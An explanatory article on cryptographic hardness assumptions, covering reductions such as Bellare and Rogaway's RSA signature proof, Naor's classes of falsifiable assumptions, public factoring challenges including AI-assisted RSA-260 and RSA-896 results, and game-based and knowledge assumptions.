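# Falsifiable hardness assumptions and what makes a cryptographic assumption acceptable

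## Why security proofs need unproved assumptions

Cryptographers who propose a new scheme usually publish a security proof with it, but the proof nearly always depends on a hardness assumption. This is an unproved claim that no attacker with stated resources can solve a stated problem with more than a stated probability. A typical theorem is that nobody can forge a scheme's signatures if factoring large numbers is hard, although nobody has proved that it is.

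A few cryptographic tasks need no unproved assumptions. The one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused, hides the message even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* also lists one-time authentication keys and joint computation among parties who are mostly honest and have private channels. For almost every other task, an attacker could in principle try every key, so security can only mean that the search takes too long. Complexity theorists have not proved this for any scheme in use. Barak (2017) writes in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* that essentially every cryptographic tool, including the widely used AES cipher, relies on something unproven.

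### Why P ≠ NP would not be enough

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Theorists call such algorithms efficient. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check, as with a completed sudoku. If P equalled NP, an attacker who could efficiently recognise the right key could also efficiently find it, and nearly all cryptography could be broken. Cryptography therefore needs P ≠ NP, but it also needs much more. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, explained what else it needs by describing imaginary worlds in which P ≠ NP but cryptography still fails.

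P ≠ NP means only that every efficient algorithm for some NP problem gets some instances wrong. Cryptography needs more, because a key generator picks instances at random and almost all of them must be hard. In the world Impagliazzo called Heuristica, NP problems have hard instances, but finding one is itself intractable. In Pessiland, hard instances are easy to produce, but nobody can produce one together with its solution. This is also useless for cryptography, because the legitimate user needs the solution to have an advantage over an eavesdropper.

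Cryptography needs, at a minimum, a one-way function, which is a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Anyone who picks a random x and computes f(x) has a hard problem along with its answer. Almost all classical cryptographic tools imply that such functions exist, as *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes, so a world without one-way functions has essentially no classical cryptography.

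One natural way to prove that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness appears not to work. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (2026) restates the known result that, unless complexity classes collapse in ways theorists think unlikely, no argument can base average-case hardness in NP on the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem if it uses an average-case solver only through its inputs and outputs and fixes all its queries in advance. Other kinds of argument remain possible.

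On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate computer-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for polynomials and arithmetic operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that this does not prove P ≠ NP, and that no full review by human mathematicians was yet on record. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not rule out Heuristica or Pessiland.

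A month earlier OpenAI had announced a result in the other direction, a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which conjectures that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the claimed algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, and that a group led by Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams was to examine the proof. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports third-hand that Williams asked OpenAI early on whether any cryptosystem would break, and that the company was reasonably sure none would. This is at least plausible, because rewriting a cipher as a logic formula adds many variables, and an algorithm that is subexponential in that larger number may be no faster than trying every key.

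### Stating an assumption exactly

"Factoring is hard" is too vague to test. Naor states assumptions with three parameters: the instance size n, the adversary's time limit t, and its success probability ε. An adversary is any algorithm that tries to break a scheme or an assumption within a resource limit. The (n, t, ε) assumption for a problem is that no algorithm running in time t succeeds on random instances of size n with probability above ε. The probability is over the choice of instance and the algorithm's coin flips.

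Because the success probability is taken over a random choice of modulus, an algorithm that factors one modulus in a thousand within time t refutes the assumption for ε = 1/2000, even though most users would never notice it. The assumption does allow for lucky guesses, a few easy instances, and attackers with far more time than t.

Theorists often drop the concrete numbers and let n grow. They require every polynomial-time algorithm to have a negligible success probability, which means one smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c once n is large enough. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^10 is not. This definition is convenient because repeating an attack that has a negligible chance of success polynomially many times still gives only a negligible chance of success.

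In a search problem, the adversary must output a solution, such as the factors of a number. In a decision problem, it must tell two kinds of sample apart. Random guessing is right half the time, so in decision problems ε bounds the adversary's advantage, the gap between how often it answers "yes" on one kind of sample and on the other. Naor's example is the pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string. The assumption is that no test running in time t distinguishes the generator's output from truly random strings with advantage above ε.

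### The problems themselves

Factoring is the oldest of the standard problems. The input is N = p·q for two random primes of n bits each, and the task is to find p and q. For N = 143 the answer is 11 and 13. According to *Open questions* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, 2024), the best known classical algorithms take time roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of N's length in bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is far faster than trying every divisor but still far from polynomial time.

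The RSA problem is to find a number a such that a^e leaves remainder s on division by N, given N, e and s but not the factors of N. With N = 143, e = 7 and s = 42, the answer is 3, since 3^7 = 2187 = 15·143 + 42. Anyone who can factor N can compute an exponent (here 103) that reverses raising to the power e, so the assumption that RSA is hard is at least as strong as the assumption that factoring is hard. It may be strictly stronger, because whether roots can be taken without factoring remains open.

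The discrete logarithm problem is to find the exponent x, given a prime P, a base g and the value h = g^x modulo P. Modulo 23, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1 and then repeat, so the discrete logarithm of 13 to base 2 is 7.

The two Diffie–Hellman problems come from a method for agreeing on a key in public. One party publishes g^a, the other publishes g^b, and both can compute g^(ab). The computational Diffie–Hellman problem is to find g^(ab) from the two published values. For example, working modulo 23, the adversary sees 8 = 2^3 and 9 = 2^5 and must find 2^15, which is 16. In the decisional version, the adversary also receives a third number and must tell whether it is 16 or a random power of 2. An algorithm for discrete logarithms would solve both versions, and an algorithm for the computational version would solve the decisional one. The assumption that the decisional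 problem is hard is therefore the strongest of the three.

Learning with errors (LWE) hides a secret in linear equations that contain small errors. For example, with the secret (3, 5) and arithmetic modulo 17, the published equations could be 2x + 7y ≈ 8, 4x + y ≈ 16 and 5x + 9y ≈ 9, whose right-hand sides are off by 1, −1 and 0. Solving the first two as if they were exact gives (4, 0), which is wrong in both coordinates and misses the third equation by 6. With two unknowns, an attacker can try all 289 pairs, but real schemes use hundreds of unknowns. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai describe the version with modulus 2 as the problem of decoding random linear codes, which people have studied since at least 1968.

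Barak sorts public-key schemes into two main families, one built on factoring and discrete logarithms and the other on lattices and codes, which includes LWE. Shor's algorithm would solve factoring and discrete logarithms in polynomial time on a large quantum computer, which is a good part of why designers turned to lattices.

### One reduction, step by step

A reduction links an assumption to a scheme. It is a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to the problem assumed to be hard. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) contains a good example to follow in full, for a way of signing with RSA.

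The signer publishes N and e and keeps secret the exponent that undoes e. To sign a message, she hashes it to a number y modulo N and takes the e-th root of y modulo N. To check a signature x, anyone can compute x^e modulo N and compare it with the message's hash. The proof works in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that everyone, including the attacker, can evaluate only by querying it. A forger gets the public key, queries the hash function, obtains signatures on messages of its choice, and wins by producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed.

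Suppose a forger wins with probability ε after a total of q queries. Bellare and Rogaway use this forger to build an inverter, an algorithm that receives N, e and a random target y and must find the e-th root of y.

1. The inverter hands N and e to the forger as a public key, and secretly picks a random number j between 1 and q.
2. When the forger queries the hash of a new message, the inverter makes up the answer. It picks a random r and returns r^e. In the toy numbers above, it picks 3 and declares the hash to be 42.
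3. The j-th message is the exception. For its hash the inverter returns the target y.
4. When the forger requests a signature on a message, the inverter returns the r behind that message's hash. This is a valid signature, although the inverter has no signing key. If the request concerns the j-th message, the inverter is stuck and gives up.
5. The forger outputs a signature x on some new message. If that message is the j-th, then x^e = y, and x is the root the inverter wanted.

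The forger cannot detect the switch. Raising to the power e only permutes the numbers modulo N, so r^e is as random as an honest hash value, as is y. Since nothing in the forger's view depends on j before the inverter aborts, the forged message is the j-th with probability at least 1/q. The inverter therefore solves the RSA problem with probability at least about ε/q, and its running time is the forger's plus one exponentiation per query. The reduction is black-box because the inverter uses only the forger's inputs and outputs.

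### What the loss costs

The division by q comes from the guess in step 1. With q = 2^30, about a billion queries, a forger that succeeds with probability ε yields an RSA solver that succeeds with probability only ε/2^30. To guarantee that no forger succeeds with probability greater than 2^−50, one must therefore assume that no RSA solver succeeds with probability greater than 2^−80, a loss of 30 bits of security.

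The number of queries may well be higher. An attacker needs the signer's cooperation for each signature but can compute hashes alone, so Bellare and Rogaway allow 2^30 signatures and 2^60 hashes. If the best RSA solver succeeds with probability 2^−61, the theorem then caps the chance of forgery at 1/2, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. A larger modulus fixes this but makes signing slower.

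They also proposed a fix, a scheme called PSS, in which the signer mixes a fresh random seed into each hash so that one message has many valid signatures. The inverter can now hide the target y in its answer to every new hash query on a message and seed by multiplying y by a different r^e each time, and it keeps separate seeds for the signatures it has to supply. Dividing almost any forgery by the matching r gives the root of y, so the inverter no longer has to guess where to place the target. They estimated that, with the factoring algorithms of the time, the plain scheme needed a 3447-bit modulus to match the guarantee of PSS with a 1024-bit modulus.

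A loose reduction does not show that a scheme can be attacked. Bellare and Rogaway said explicitly that the plain scheme was not a bad one. The thirty or sixty bits measure how much security the proof fails to guarantee, so a user who relies on the theorem to choose key sizes must use larger keys to make up for them.

### Alice's new signature scheme

A tight reduction can still be worthless, as the story that opens Naor's paper shows. Alice tells Bob about her new signature scheme, which has a 120-bit public key and 160-bit signatures, and Bob asks what assumption it rests on. The scheme uses a new hash function h and a new trapdoor permutation f, a shuffling of numbers that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can undo. The signature on a message m is f^−1(h(m)). Alice assumes that it is hard to produce a new message with a valid signature, even after seeing many signed messages.

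Bob might worry that f and h are new and untried, but Naor is more bothered that it is unclear whether Alice has assumed anything weaker than "this signature scheme is secure". Her scheme has the same shape as the one in the reduction above, with f in place of RSA. Bellare and Rogaway assumed only that RSA roots are hard to find, treated the hash as ideal, and had to work to prove from this that the signatures are unforgeable. Alice's proof would take one line and lose no bits of security, because a forger breaks her assumption by definition.

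In Naor's terms, a proof that scheme X is secure under assumption A shows that either X is secure or A is false. Someone deciding whether to use X therefore still has to judge whether A is true.

Some cryptographic assumptions come with a puzzle whose solution would immediately refute them, while others could be false without any agreed way to show it. Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how hard it would be to show that they are false, if they are.

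One test of an assumption is whether it is independent of the scheme that relies on it. Factoring was a known problem long before anyone used it to sign messages, and many schemes rely on its hardness. Only one scheme relies on Alice's assumption.

Even for the most respected assumptions, the only evidence of hardness is a record of failed attempts to break them. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason why factoring or discrete logarithms should be intractable, and that confidence in them came from twenty years of failure to find a good method. Such a record covers only published attempts. In November 2026, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain that AI laboratories held unpublished results that would break some of the cryptography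 now in use, though he did not know which. He stressed that he was passing on what others had told him, and nobody had publicly shown a practical attack on RSA.

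## Naor's classes: how an assumption can be shown false

A security proof is little help in deciding whether to use a scheme if the assumption behind it could be false and still look true. Naor argued in 2003 that nobody can evaluate an assumption unless there is a constructive way to show that it is false, if it is. How hard it is to check that demonstration should then count heavily in whether cryptographers accept the assumption. He had lectured on the subject in 2000, under the title *What is a proper cryptographic assumption, or The complexity of refutation*.

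Naor's way to show an assumption false is to solve a challenge, a problem instance that a scheme's designer or a wary user publishes for anyone to try. If the assumption is false, somebody can solve the challenge in time related to the time a break takes, and others can check the solution. A good challenge is short and easy to generate, and ideally checking an answer requires only computing a simple function. It also helps if everyone can check the answer, because otherwise a trusted party has to hold secret information and might leak it.

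### The falsifier and the adversary

Naor calls the algorithm that solves the challenge the falsifier. It only receives the challenge and returns an answer, whereas an adversary may interact with the system it attacks, as a signature forger does when it asks for signatures on messages of its choice. The person who publishes a challenge and the person who solves it can therefore be strangers who communicate nothing beyond the challenge and the answer.

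The falsifier must also succeed far more often than an adversary, which can refute an assumption by succeeding with probability just over ε, perhaps one in a million. Few people would enter a contest with such low odds. Naor regarded the acceptance of a protocol as a social process and wanted to encourage people to try, so he required the falsifier to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. The δ allows for the chance that a particular challenge cannot feasibly be solved even though the assumption is false.

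### The definitions

An (n, t, ε) assumption is *efficiently falsifiable* if there are a distribution of challenges and a verification procedure V, which accepts or rejects proposed solutions, such that:

1. Drawing a random challenge takes time polynomial in n, log 1/ε and log 1/δ.
2. V runs in time polynomial in the same three quantities.
3. If the assumption is false, some falsifier finds a solution that V accepts, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in the running time of the adversary that breaks the assumption and in n, log 1/ε and log 1/δ.
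4. If some falsifier solves random challenges with probability γ, then some adversary breaks the original assumption, with a running time and success probability polynomially related to the falsifier's time and to γ.

Condition 4 rules out challenges that people could solve without learning anything about the assumption. Without it, a sum for schoolchildren would do.

An assumption is *falsifiable* if it meets the same conditions, except that the time to draw a challenge and the time to check a solution may depend on 1/ε instead of log 1/ε. It is *somewhat falsifiable* if V's running time may depend on both 1/ε and the falsifier's running time, so that V can run the falsifier's program and see whether it works. Naor considered this a last resort, because the person who proposes a falsifier and the protocol's designer may belong to different organisations, and he wanted their interaction to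 be as simple as possible.

When ε is small, 1/ε is far larger than its logarithm. For ε = 2^−20, log 1/ε is 20 and 1/ε is about a million. For ε = 2^−80, log 1/ε is 80 and 1/ε is about 10^24, so nobody could print a challenge of length 1/ε.

Naor placed each assumption in the best class he could find for it. He said he did not know how to prove that an assumption does not belong in a better class, so a new challenge could move any of the assumptions below into one.

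### Eight million moduli in 800 bytes

Discrete logarithms are an easy case because a single random instance is a fair challenge. To find the logarithm of 13 to base 2 modulo 23, a falsifier can pick a random r, say 3, and multiply 13 by 2^3 to get 12. If an algorithm finds that the logarithm of 12 is 10, the falsifier subtracts 3 to get the answer, 7. Even if the algorithm works on only one value in a million, the falsifier can keep re-randomising the published value until it succeeds. Theorists call such problems random self-reducible. Naor also puts the Diffie–Hellman problems in this group, along with some lattice problems for which Miklós Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork found reductions with a similar effect.

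Nobody knows how to re-randomise a modulus in this way, so a challenge for factoring takes more work to design. Let n = 1024, which gives 2048-bit moduli like those in common use, and let ε = 2^−20. If some algorithm quickly factors slightly more than one modulus in 2^20 and fails on all the others, the assumption is false. But if the designer publishes one random modulus, the algorithm has only about one chance in a million of factoring it. The challenge would almost certainly go unsolved, and people would take that as support for a false assumption.

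The designer could instead publish a long list and accept the factors of any number on it. A list of 2^23 moduli, about eight million, would contain eight easy ones on average. But the list would fill two gigabytes, and its length would grow in proportion to 1/ε, so it would show only that factoring is falsifiable, not that it is efficiently falsifiable.

Naor describes the list without writing it out. The designer publishes a hash function h, which maps 2048-bit numbers to k-bit strings, and a random k-bit target c. A solution is any pair of 1024-bit primes p and q with h(p·q) = c. Anyone can check a solution by testing p and q for primality, multiplying them, and comparing the hash of the product with c. The list consists of the moduli that hash to c, and nobody, including the designer, has to know any of them in advance.

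The target must be short enough that some easy modulus hashes to it, and long enough that the list stays manageable. The lengths printed in Naor's paper do not settle k, because he gives the hash output and the target different lengths and treats the input as n bits long, although the product of two n-bit primes has about 2n. The right length follows from a count:

1. There are about 2^(n−1)/(n ln 2) primes of n bits, by the prime number theorem. Half the square of this is the number of moduli, which for n = 1024 is about 2^2026.
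2. More than one in 2^20 of these is easy, so there are more than 2^2006 easy moduli.
3. A modulus hashes to a random k-bit target with probability 2^−k. With k = 2003, more than eight easy moduli hash to c on average.
4. An average of eight could still hide many targets with none. To prevent this, the designer draws h from a pairwise independent family, which means that the hashes of any two different numbers are as independent as two random strings. The variance of the count is then no larger than its mean, and by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of having no easy modulus is at most 1/8.
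5. If the designer publishes ten independent pairs (h, c) and accepts a solution to any of them, the chance that all ten lack an easy modulus is at most 8^−10, or 2^−30.

In general, k is about 2n − 2 log n − log 1/ε − 5, with logarithms to base 2. In a standard family, h is described by two 2048-bit numbers, so the pair (h, c) takes fewer than 800 bytes. Making ε a thousand times smaller shortens c by ten bits.

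The falsifier must run the adversary on every 2048-bit string that hashes to c. There are 2^45 of these strings, about 35 trillion, because only one string in four million is a product of two 1024-bit primes and the falsifier cannot identify those beforehand. That number is polynomial in n and 1/ε but not in log 1/ε. Naor's prose lets the falsifier's running time grow with 1/ε, but condition 3, as printed, has log 1/ε. His own argument for factoring would fail under the printed condition, so he presumably meant 1/ε.

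Condition 4 roughly holds. Someone who wants to factor a given N can pick h, compute c = h(N) and give (h, c) to a falsifier. The falsifier factors one of about eight million moduli, and that modulus is N with probability about one in eight million. A solved challenge is therefore evidence that someone can factor random moduli at a rate not far below ε.

### Why other assumptions do worse

The same method works for a one-way permutation, a function that shuffles the n-bit strings and is hard to invert. Every string is an output, so the falsifier can list the strings that hash to c and try to invert each. Naor therefore counts the assumption that a given permutation is one-way as efficiently falsifiable. He could not do the same for one-way functions in general, because their outputs may be so sparse among all strings that nobody can find one except by computing it from an input. The designer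 then has to publish about 1/ε outputs and ask for an inverse of any one, so the assumption is falsifiable but not efficiently falsifiable.

RSA is also in the falsifiable class, because its challenge lacks a check that the factoring challenge relies on. A pair of primes proves that the modulus had the right form, but a root does not. If the designer described the moduli by a hash condition, a falsifier could pick a prime that satisfies it and easily take roots modulo that prime. So the designer has to generate about 1/ε genuine moduli and publish them all.

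For a pseudorandom generator, the designer publishes many pairs of strings, one truly random and one produced by the generator, and asks solvers to tell which is which in a fraction 1/2 + ε/2 of the pairs. Distinguishing such a small advantage from luck takes on the order of 1/ε² pairs, or about a trillion for ε = 2^−20. The verifier must also keep the correct answers secret. Naor admits that this secrecy strictly violates his definition, but he still classes pseudorandom generators among the falsifiable assumptions.

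Assumptions that let the adversary make queries belong to the somewhat falsifiable class. Naor's example is Difference RSA. The attacker receives N, e and a number D, submits as many values x as it likes, and for each receives a y such that x^e − y^e leaves remainder D modulo N. It must then find a new such pair without help. With N = 143, e = 7 and D = 57, an attacker who submits 3 receives 2, since 3^7 and 2^7 leave remainders 42 and 128, and 42 − 128 leaves remainder 57. No published challenge could contain the answers, because the attacker chooses its queries as it goes and their number has no fixed bound. The verifier has to generate moduli whose factors it knows, so that it can compute the answers, and run the claimant's program about 1/ε times.

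Signatures are in the same position, since a forger chooses which messages it wants signed and which message to forge. So are block ciphers such as AES, which scramble fixed-size blocks of data under a secret key. The attacker may ask for the encryption or decryption of blocks it chooses, and must then distinguish the cipher's value at a new point from a random value. Naor also puts nearly all definitions of secure encryption here. The exception is for public-key schemes that encrypt one bit at a time and face only an attacker who chooses what to encrypt. This attacker can encrypt bits without help by using the public key, so a list of encrypted bits can serve as the challenge.

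Some assumptions fit none of the classes. One example is the assumption that a given proof system is zero-knowledge, meaning that it convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Formally, for every verifier, even one that cheats, there must be a simulator that produces conversations indistinguishable from the real ones without the prover's help. To refute this, a falsifier would have to present a verifier for which no simulator exists, but running a verifier cannot show that it has no simulator. Naor found the same obstacle in the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which also requires that for every program a second program exists. Witness indistinguishability, a weaker property of proof systems, avoids the problem because it requires only that a verifier cannot tell which of several possible secrets the prover used, which an experiment can test.

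### What the classes leave out

Naor's classes rank assumptions by how easily people could find out that they are false, not by how likely they are to be true. The security of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers in the world, is only a "somewhat falsifiable" assumption, while a permutation invented yesterday can support an "efficiently falsifiable" one. Confidence in AES rests on the efforts of people who have tried to break it. Naor concedes that the history of such attempts is a major reason to adopt an assumption and that his classification completely ignores it. He adds that a good challenge helps to create a history, which is fair, since it gives people a specific problem to attack.

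Cryptographers can build block ciphers that are better founded than AES, with security that follows from the hardness of factoring or of the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. But AES and similar ciphers are several orders of magnitude faster, and their security does not seem to reduce to any assumption simpler than "this scheme is secure". Naor said the most outstanding problem his approach raised was to find a block cipher with competitive speed and a short, meaningful challenge. He also wanted to extend the approach beyond mathematics to physical devices and the abilities of human users.

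The classes are more useful for judging what a proof achieves. Naor considers a proof interesting if it bases a system's security on an efficiently falsifiable assumption when that security is apparently not efficiently falsifiable itself. Alice's proof still leaves her with a somewhat falsifiable claim about her own signatures. The RSA proof of Bellare and Rogaway instead bases security on a falsifiable claim about roots, though only in the random oracle model. When a real hash function replaces the random one, the assumption the proof needs about that function is often no simpler than the security of the whole system.

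The classification also misses some advances. One of the best-known theorems in the field is that any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. Both assumptions are in the falsifiable class, so the theorem does not count as an improvement by this measure.

An assumption also does not necessarily belong to the same class as one that implies it. Suppose that a signature scheme is secure if factoring is hard. The factoring challenge cannot be used to test the signature scheme, because someone who solves it has not necessarily forged a signature. The security proof would no longer apply, but the scheme might still be secure. Naor requires that a solved challenge lead to a break of the assumption being tested.

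### The RSA numbers

The best-known public challenge began in 1991, twelve years before Naor's paper. RSA Security, a company founded by the inventors of RSA, published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash for the factors. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* tells the history. Prizes went as high as $200,000 before the contest ended in 2007. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, the team that factored RSA-768 was too late to collect $50,000.

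People kept factoring the numbers even without prizes. The table's dates up to 2020 come from *Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept at LORIA, a French computer science laboratory. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that some of the names give a number's length in decimal digits and others give it in bits.

| Number | Length in bits | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 663 | May 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 |
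| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 |

The factoring of RSA-260 illustrates Naor's idea. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260" and claimed to have used only paper and pencil. Nobody knew his method, but one division confirmed the result. Scientific American guessed, wrongly, that he had tried primes at random. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), the technical account that Lu published six days later describes the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size. He had moved its heavy stages to graphics processors (GPUs) with the help of AI coding agents. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and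 he put the cost of the main stage at a tenth of the previous public state of the art.

RSA-896 was factored less than a month later. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to adapt the same open-source program to GPUs. The run took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, about 30 GPU-years in total. Weis said that the work did not significantly speed up the algorithm itself or affect 2048-bit keys, but showed that anyone with a large data centre is increasingly able to attack old 1024-bit keys.

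These solutions are weaker evidence about the hardness of factoring than one might expect because, as Naor foresaw, a correct answer does not prove how long it took to find. A solver with more computing power than the designer allowed for can win by brute force without contradicting the formal assumption, which covers only algorithms that run within time t. The factors of RSA-260 would be the same whether they came from a two-week run of a known method or from a new algorithm that works in seconds. To judge the safety of larger keys, people need to know which method was used and how much computation it took. Cook estimates from standard formulas that breaking a 2048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much work as RSA-260 if the algorithms do not improve. By contrast, in 2022 a new algorithm solved a published challenge for the key-exchange scheme SIKE in minutes.

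The RSA list is also a cruder test than the hash-based challenge. It contains only a few numbers at widely spaced sizes, so it would probably never expose an algorithm that factors one modulus in a million. Its solvers also receive only the number, whereas a real attacker may have access to a device that applies the secret key on request. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes such an attack from September 2026, which awaits peer review. Given billions of answers from the device, the attack would cut the work of attacking a 2048-bit key from 2^112 operations to 2^90, and no factoring contest would have revealed it.

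The Technical University of Darmstadt hosts similar public contests for lattice problems, in which entrants search for short vectors in lattices or for the secret behind a set of LWE equations. Checking an LWE answer is as easy as checking factors, because anyone can put the proposed secret into the equations and see whether the errors are small.

In late November 2026, rumours about AI laboratories came to include a polynomial-time factoring algorithm and an outright break of 2048-bit RSA. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) notes that the factoring results Google Research published on 25 November concern subexponential methods, so they amount to neither. A laboratory with a practical method could prove it by posting one prime factor of RSA-2048, the largest of the RSA numbers, without revealing how it found the factor. No one had done so by early December, when Tom's Hardware's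 *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that RSA still stood. This is weak evidence that no laboratory has such a method, because one that did would have no obligation to publish the factor.

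## Assumptions as games with a referee, and the knowledge assumptions that do not fit

Naor's classes require a challenge that a stranger can solve without contacting the person who published it. Most cryptographers now use a looser definition, which Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs gave in 2011. They call an assumption falsifiable if it can be described as a game between an adversary and a referee that is an efficient algorithm. The referee, called the challenger in the literature, sends the adversary its input, answers any queries the game allows, and decides whether the adversary has won.

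*Fiat-Shamir for Proofs Lacks a Proof Even in the Presence of Shared Entanglement* (2022) represents such an assumption as a pair (Γ, c), where Γ is the referee and c is the probability of winning that anyone can reach without skill. The assumption is that no efficient adversary wins with probability more than negligibly above c.

In the factoring game, the referee multiplies two random primes, sends the product, and accepts if the adversary returns the primes, so c is 0. For a decision problem, the referee flips a coin, sends one of two kinds of sample depending on the result, and accepts if the adversary guesses how the coin landed, so c is 1/2. In the signature game, the referee generates the keys, signs whatever the forger asks it to sign, and checks the forgery.

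Someone who claims to have refuted such an assumption hands over a program, and anyone can run it against the referee enough times to measure how often it wins.

### What the looser definition admits

Signatures, AES and the other assumptions that Naor could class only as "somewhat falsifiable" are falsifiable under the game-based definition. Because the referee may keep secrets, the definition also removes Naor's difficulty with pseudorandom generators. Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, say that the game-based definition covers essentially all standard assumptions, including one-way functions, RSA and LWE.

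The definition also covers Alice's assumption that her own signature scheme is secure, because the signature game has an efficient referee for any scheme. A proof from a falsifiable assumption can therefore still be circular. Gentry and Wichs defined the class this broadly because they wanted to prove that no falsifiable assumption can support a certain kind of scheme, and such a theorem is stronger when it covers more assumptions.

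Some assumptions are still excluded because no efficient algorithm could act as the referee. In *Gentry-Wichs Is Tight*, Lipmaa and Pavlyk use assumptions in which the adversary may first query an oracle that computes discrete logarithms and must then break a fresh problem instance without it. An efficient referee could answer those queries only if discrete logarithms were easy to compute.

Witness encryption is excluded because the referee could not efficiently tell who won. It lets anyone encrypt a message under a mathematical statement, so that any proof of the statement decrypts it. It is secure if encrypting under a false statement hides the message. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, point out that the referee would have to check that the adversary's chosen statement is false, which it cannot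 do efficiently. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that the scrambled versions of any two programs with the same behaviour look alike. It faces the same obstacle, because a referee would have to verify that the two programs agree on every input.

A security claim may follow from assumptions that have a referee even if the claim itself has none. For example, cryptographers have built obfuscation for non-quantum programs from falsifiable assumptions.

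### What it means to know an exponent

Knowledge assumptions have no referee because of their logical form. Ivan Damgård introduced the best-known one, KEA1, and used it to build encryption schemes. Bellare and Palacio, in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, set it up with a prime q for which 2q + 1 is also prime, and a base g whose powers modulo 2q + 1 repeat after q steps. The earlier discrete logarithm example fits, with base 2, modulus 23 and q = 11.

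The adversary receives g and g^a, where a is secret, and must output two numbers C and Y such that Y = C^a. One way is to choose an exponent c and compute C = g^c and Y = (g^a)^c. For example, working modulo 23 with g = 2 and a = 3, the adversary sees 2 and 8. If it chooses c = 5, it outputs C = 2^5 = 9 and Y = 8^5 = 16, which is a valid pair because 9^3 = 16. Roughly, KEA1 claims that there is no other way, so an adversary that outputs a valid pair must know c.

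Since nobody can look inside an arbitrary program and see what it knows, cryptographers define knowledge through a second program. An extractor receives the same inputs as the adversary and outputs the exponent. Formally, KEA1 states that for every polynomial-size adversary A there are a polynomial-size extractor E and a negligible function ν such that, for all q and g of size n and a random a,

Pr[Y = C^a and g^c ≠ C] ≤ ν(n),

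where (C, Y) = A(q, g, g^a) and c = E(q, g, g^a).

The extractor may depend on the adversary in any way. It can contain the adversary's entire code and any information about how that code works. If the adversary flips coins, the extractor must also receive the results. Otherwise the assumption would be false, because an adversary could choose c at random and the extractor could not recover it.

For any particular A and E, the formula describes an ordinary game. The referee knows a, so it can check both Y = C^a and g^c = C. The difficulty comes from the words before the formula, "for every adversary there is an extractor". Naor met the same difficulty with zero-knowledge simulators. Refuting KEA1 requires an adversary and a proof that every possible extractor fails against it, and when a referee sees one extractor fail, another might still succeed. The adversary's output cannot refute the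 assumption either, because every power of g has an exponent. A suitable c therefore always exists, and the only uncertainty is whether an efficient program can find it.

A fast algorithm for discrete logarithms would make KEA1 true, because an extractor could compute the logarithm of C. KEA1 is therefore useful only together with the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard.

Other knowledge assumptions have the same form. *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2011) defines an extractable hash function h. Suppose an efficient adversary receives h and an auxiliary input z (any other information it might hold) and outputs a string y that is the hash of something. Then an extractor that receives the same h and z must output an x with h(x) = y, except with negligible probability. For the function to be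 useful, almost no strings of the right length can be hashes, because otherwise the adversary could output a random string and have a good chance of hitting a valid hash without knowing any x behind it. The paper proposes a candidate based on a knowledge-of-exponent assumption and others based on lattice-related knapsack problems. It also suggests that ordinary hash functions such as SHA-2 may meet a weaker version of the definition.

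### Canetti's holes in a reduction

Ran Canetti, who co-wrote that paper, has argued that such claims are not really assumptions. In his slides for a 2013 panel, *It's Not The Assumption, It's The Reduction*, he imagines that somebody proves P = NP with a proof that yields no algorithm. The claim that no efficient factoring algorithm exists would then be false, but people would still not know how to factor efficiently. A reduction from a signature scheme to factoring would be as useful as before, because it would still turn any actual forger into an actual factoring program.

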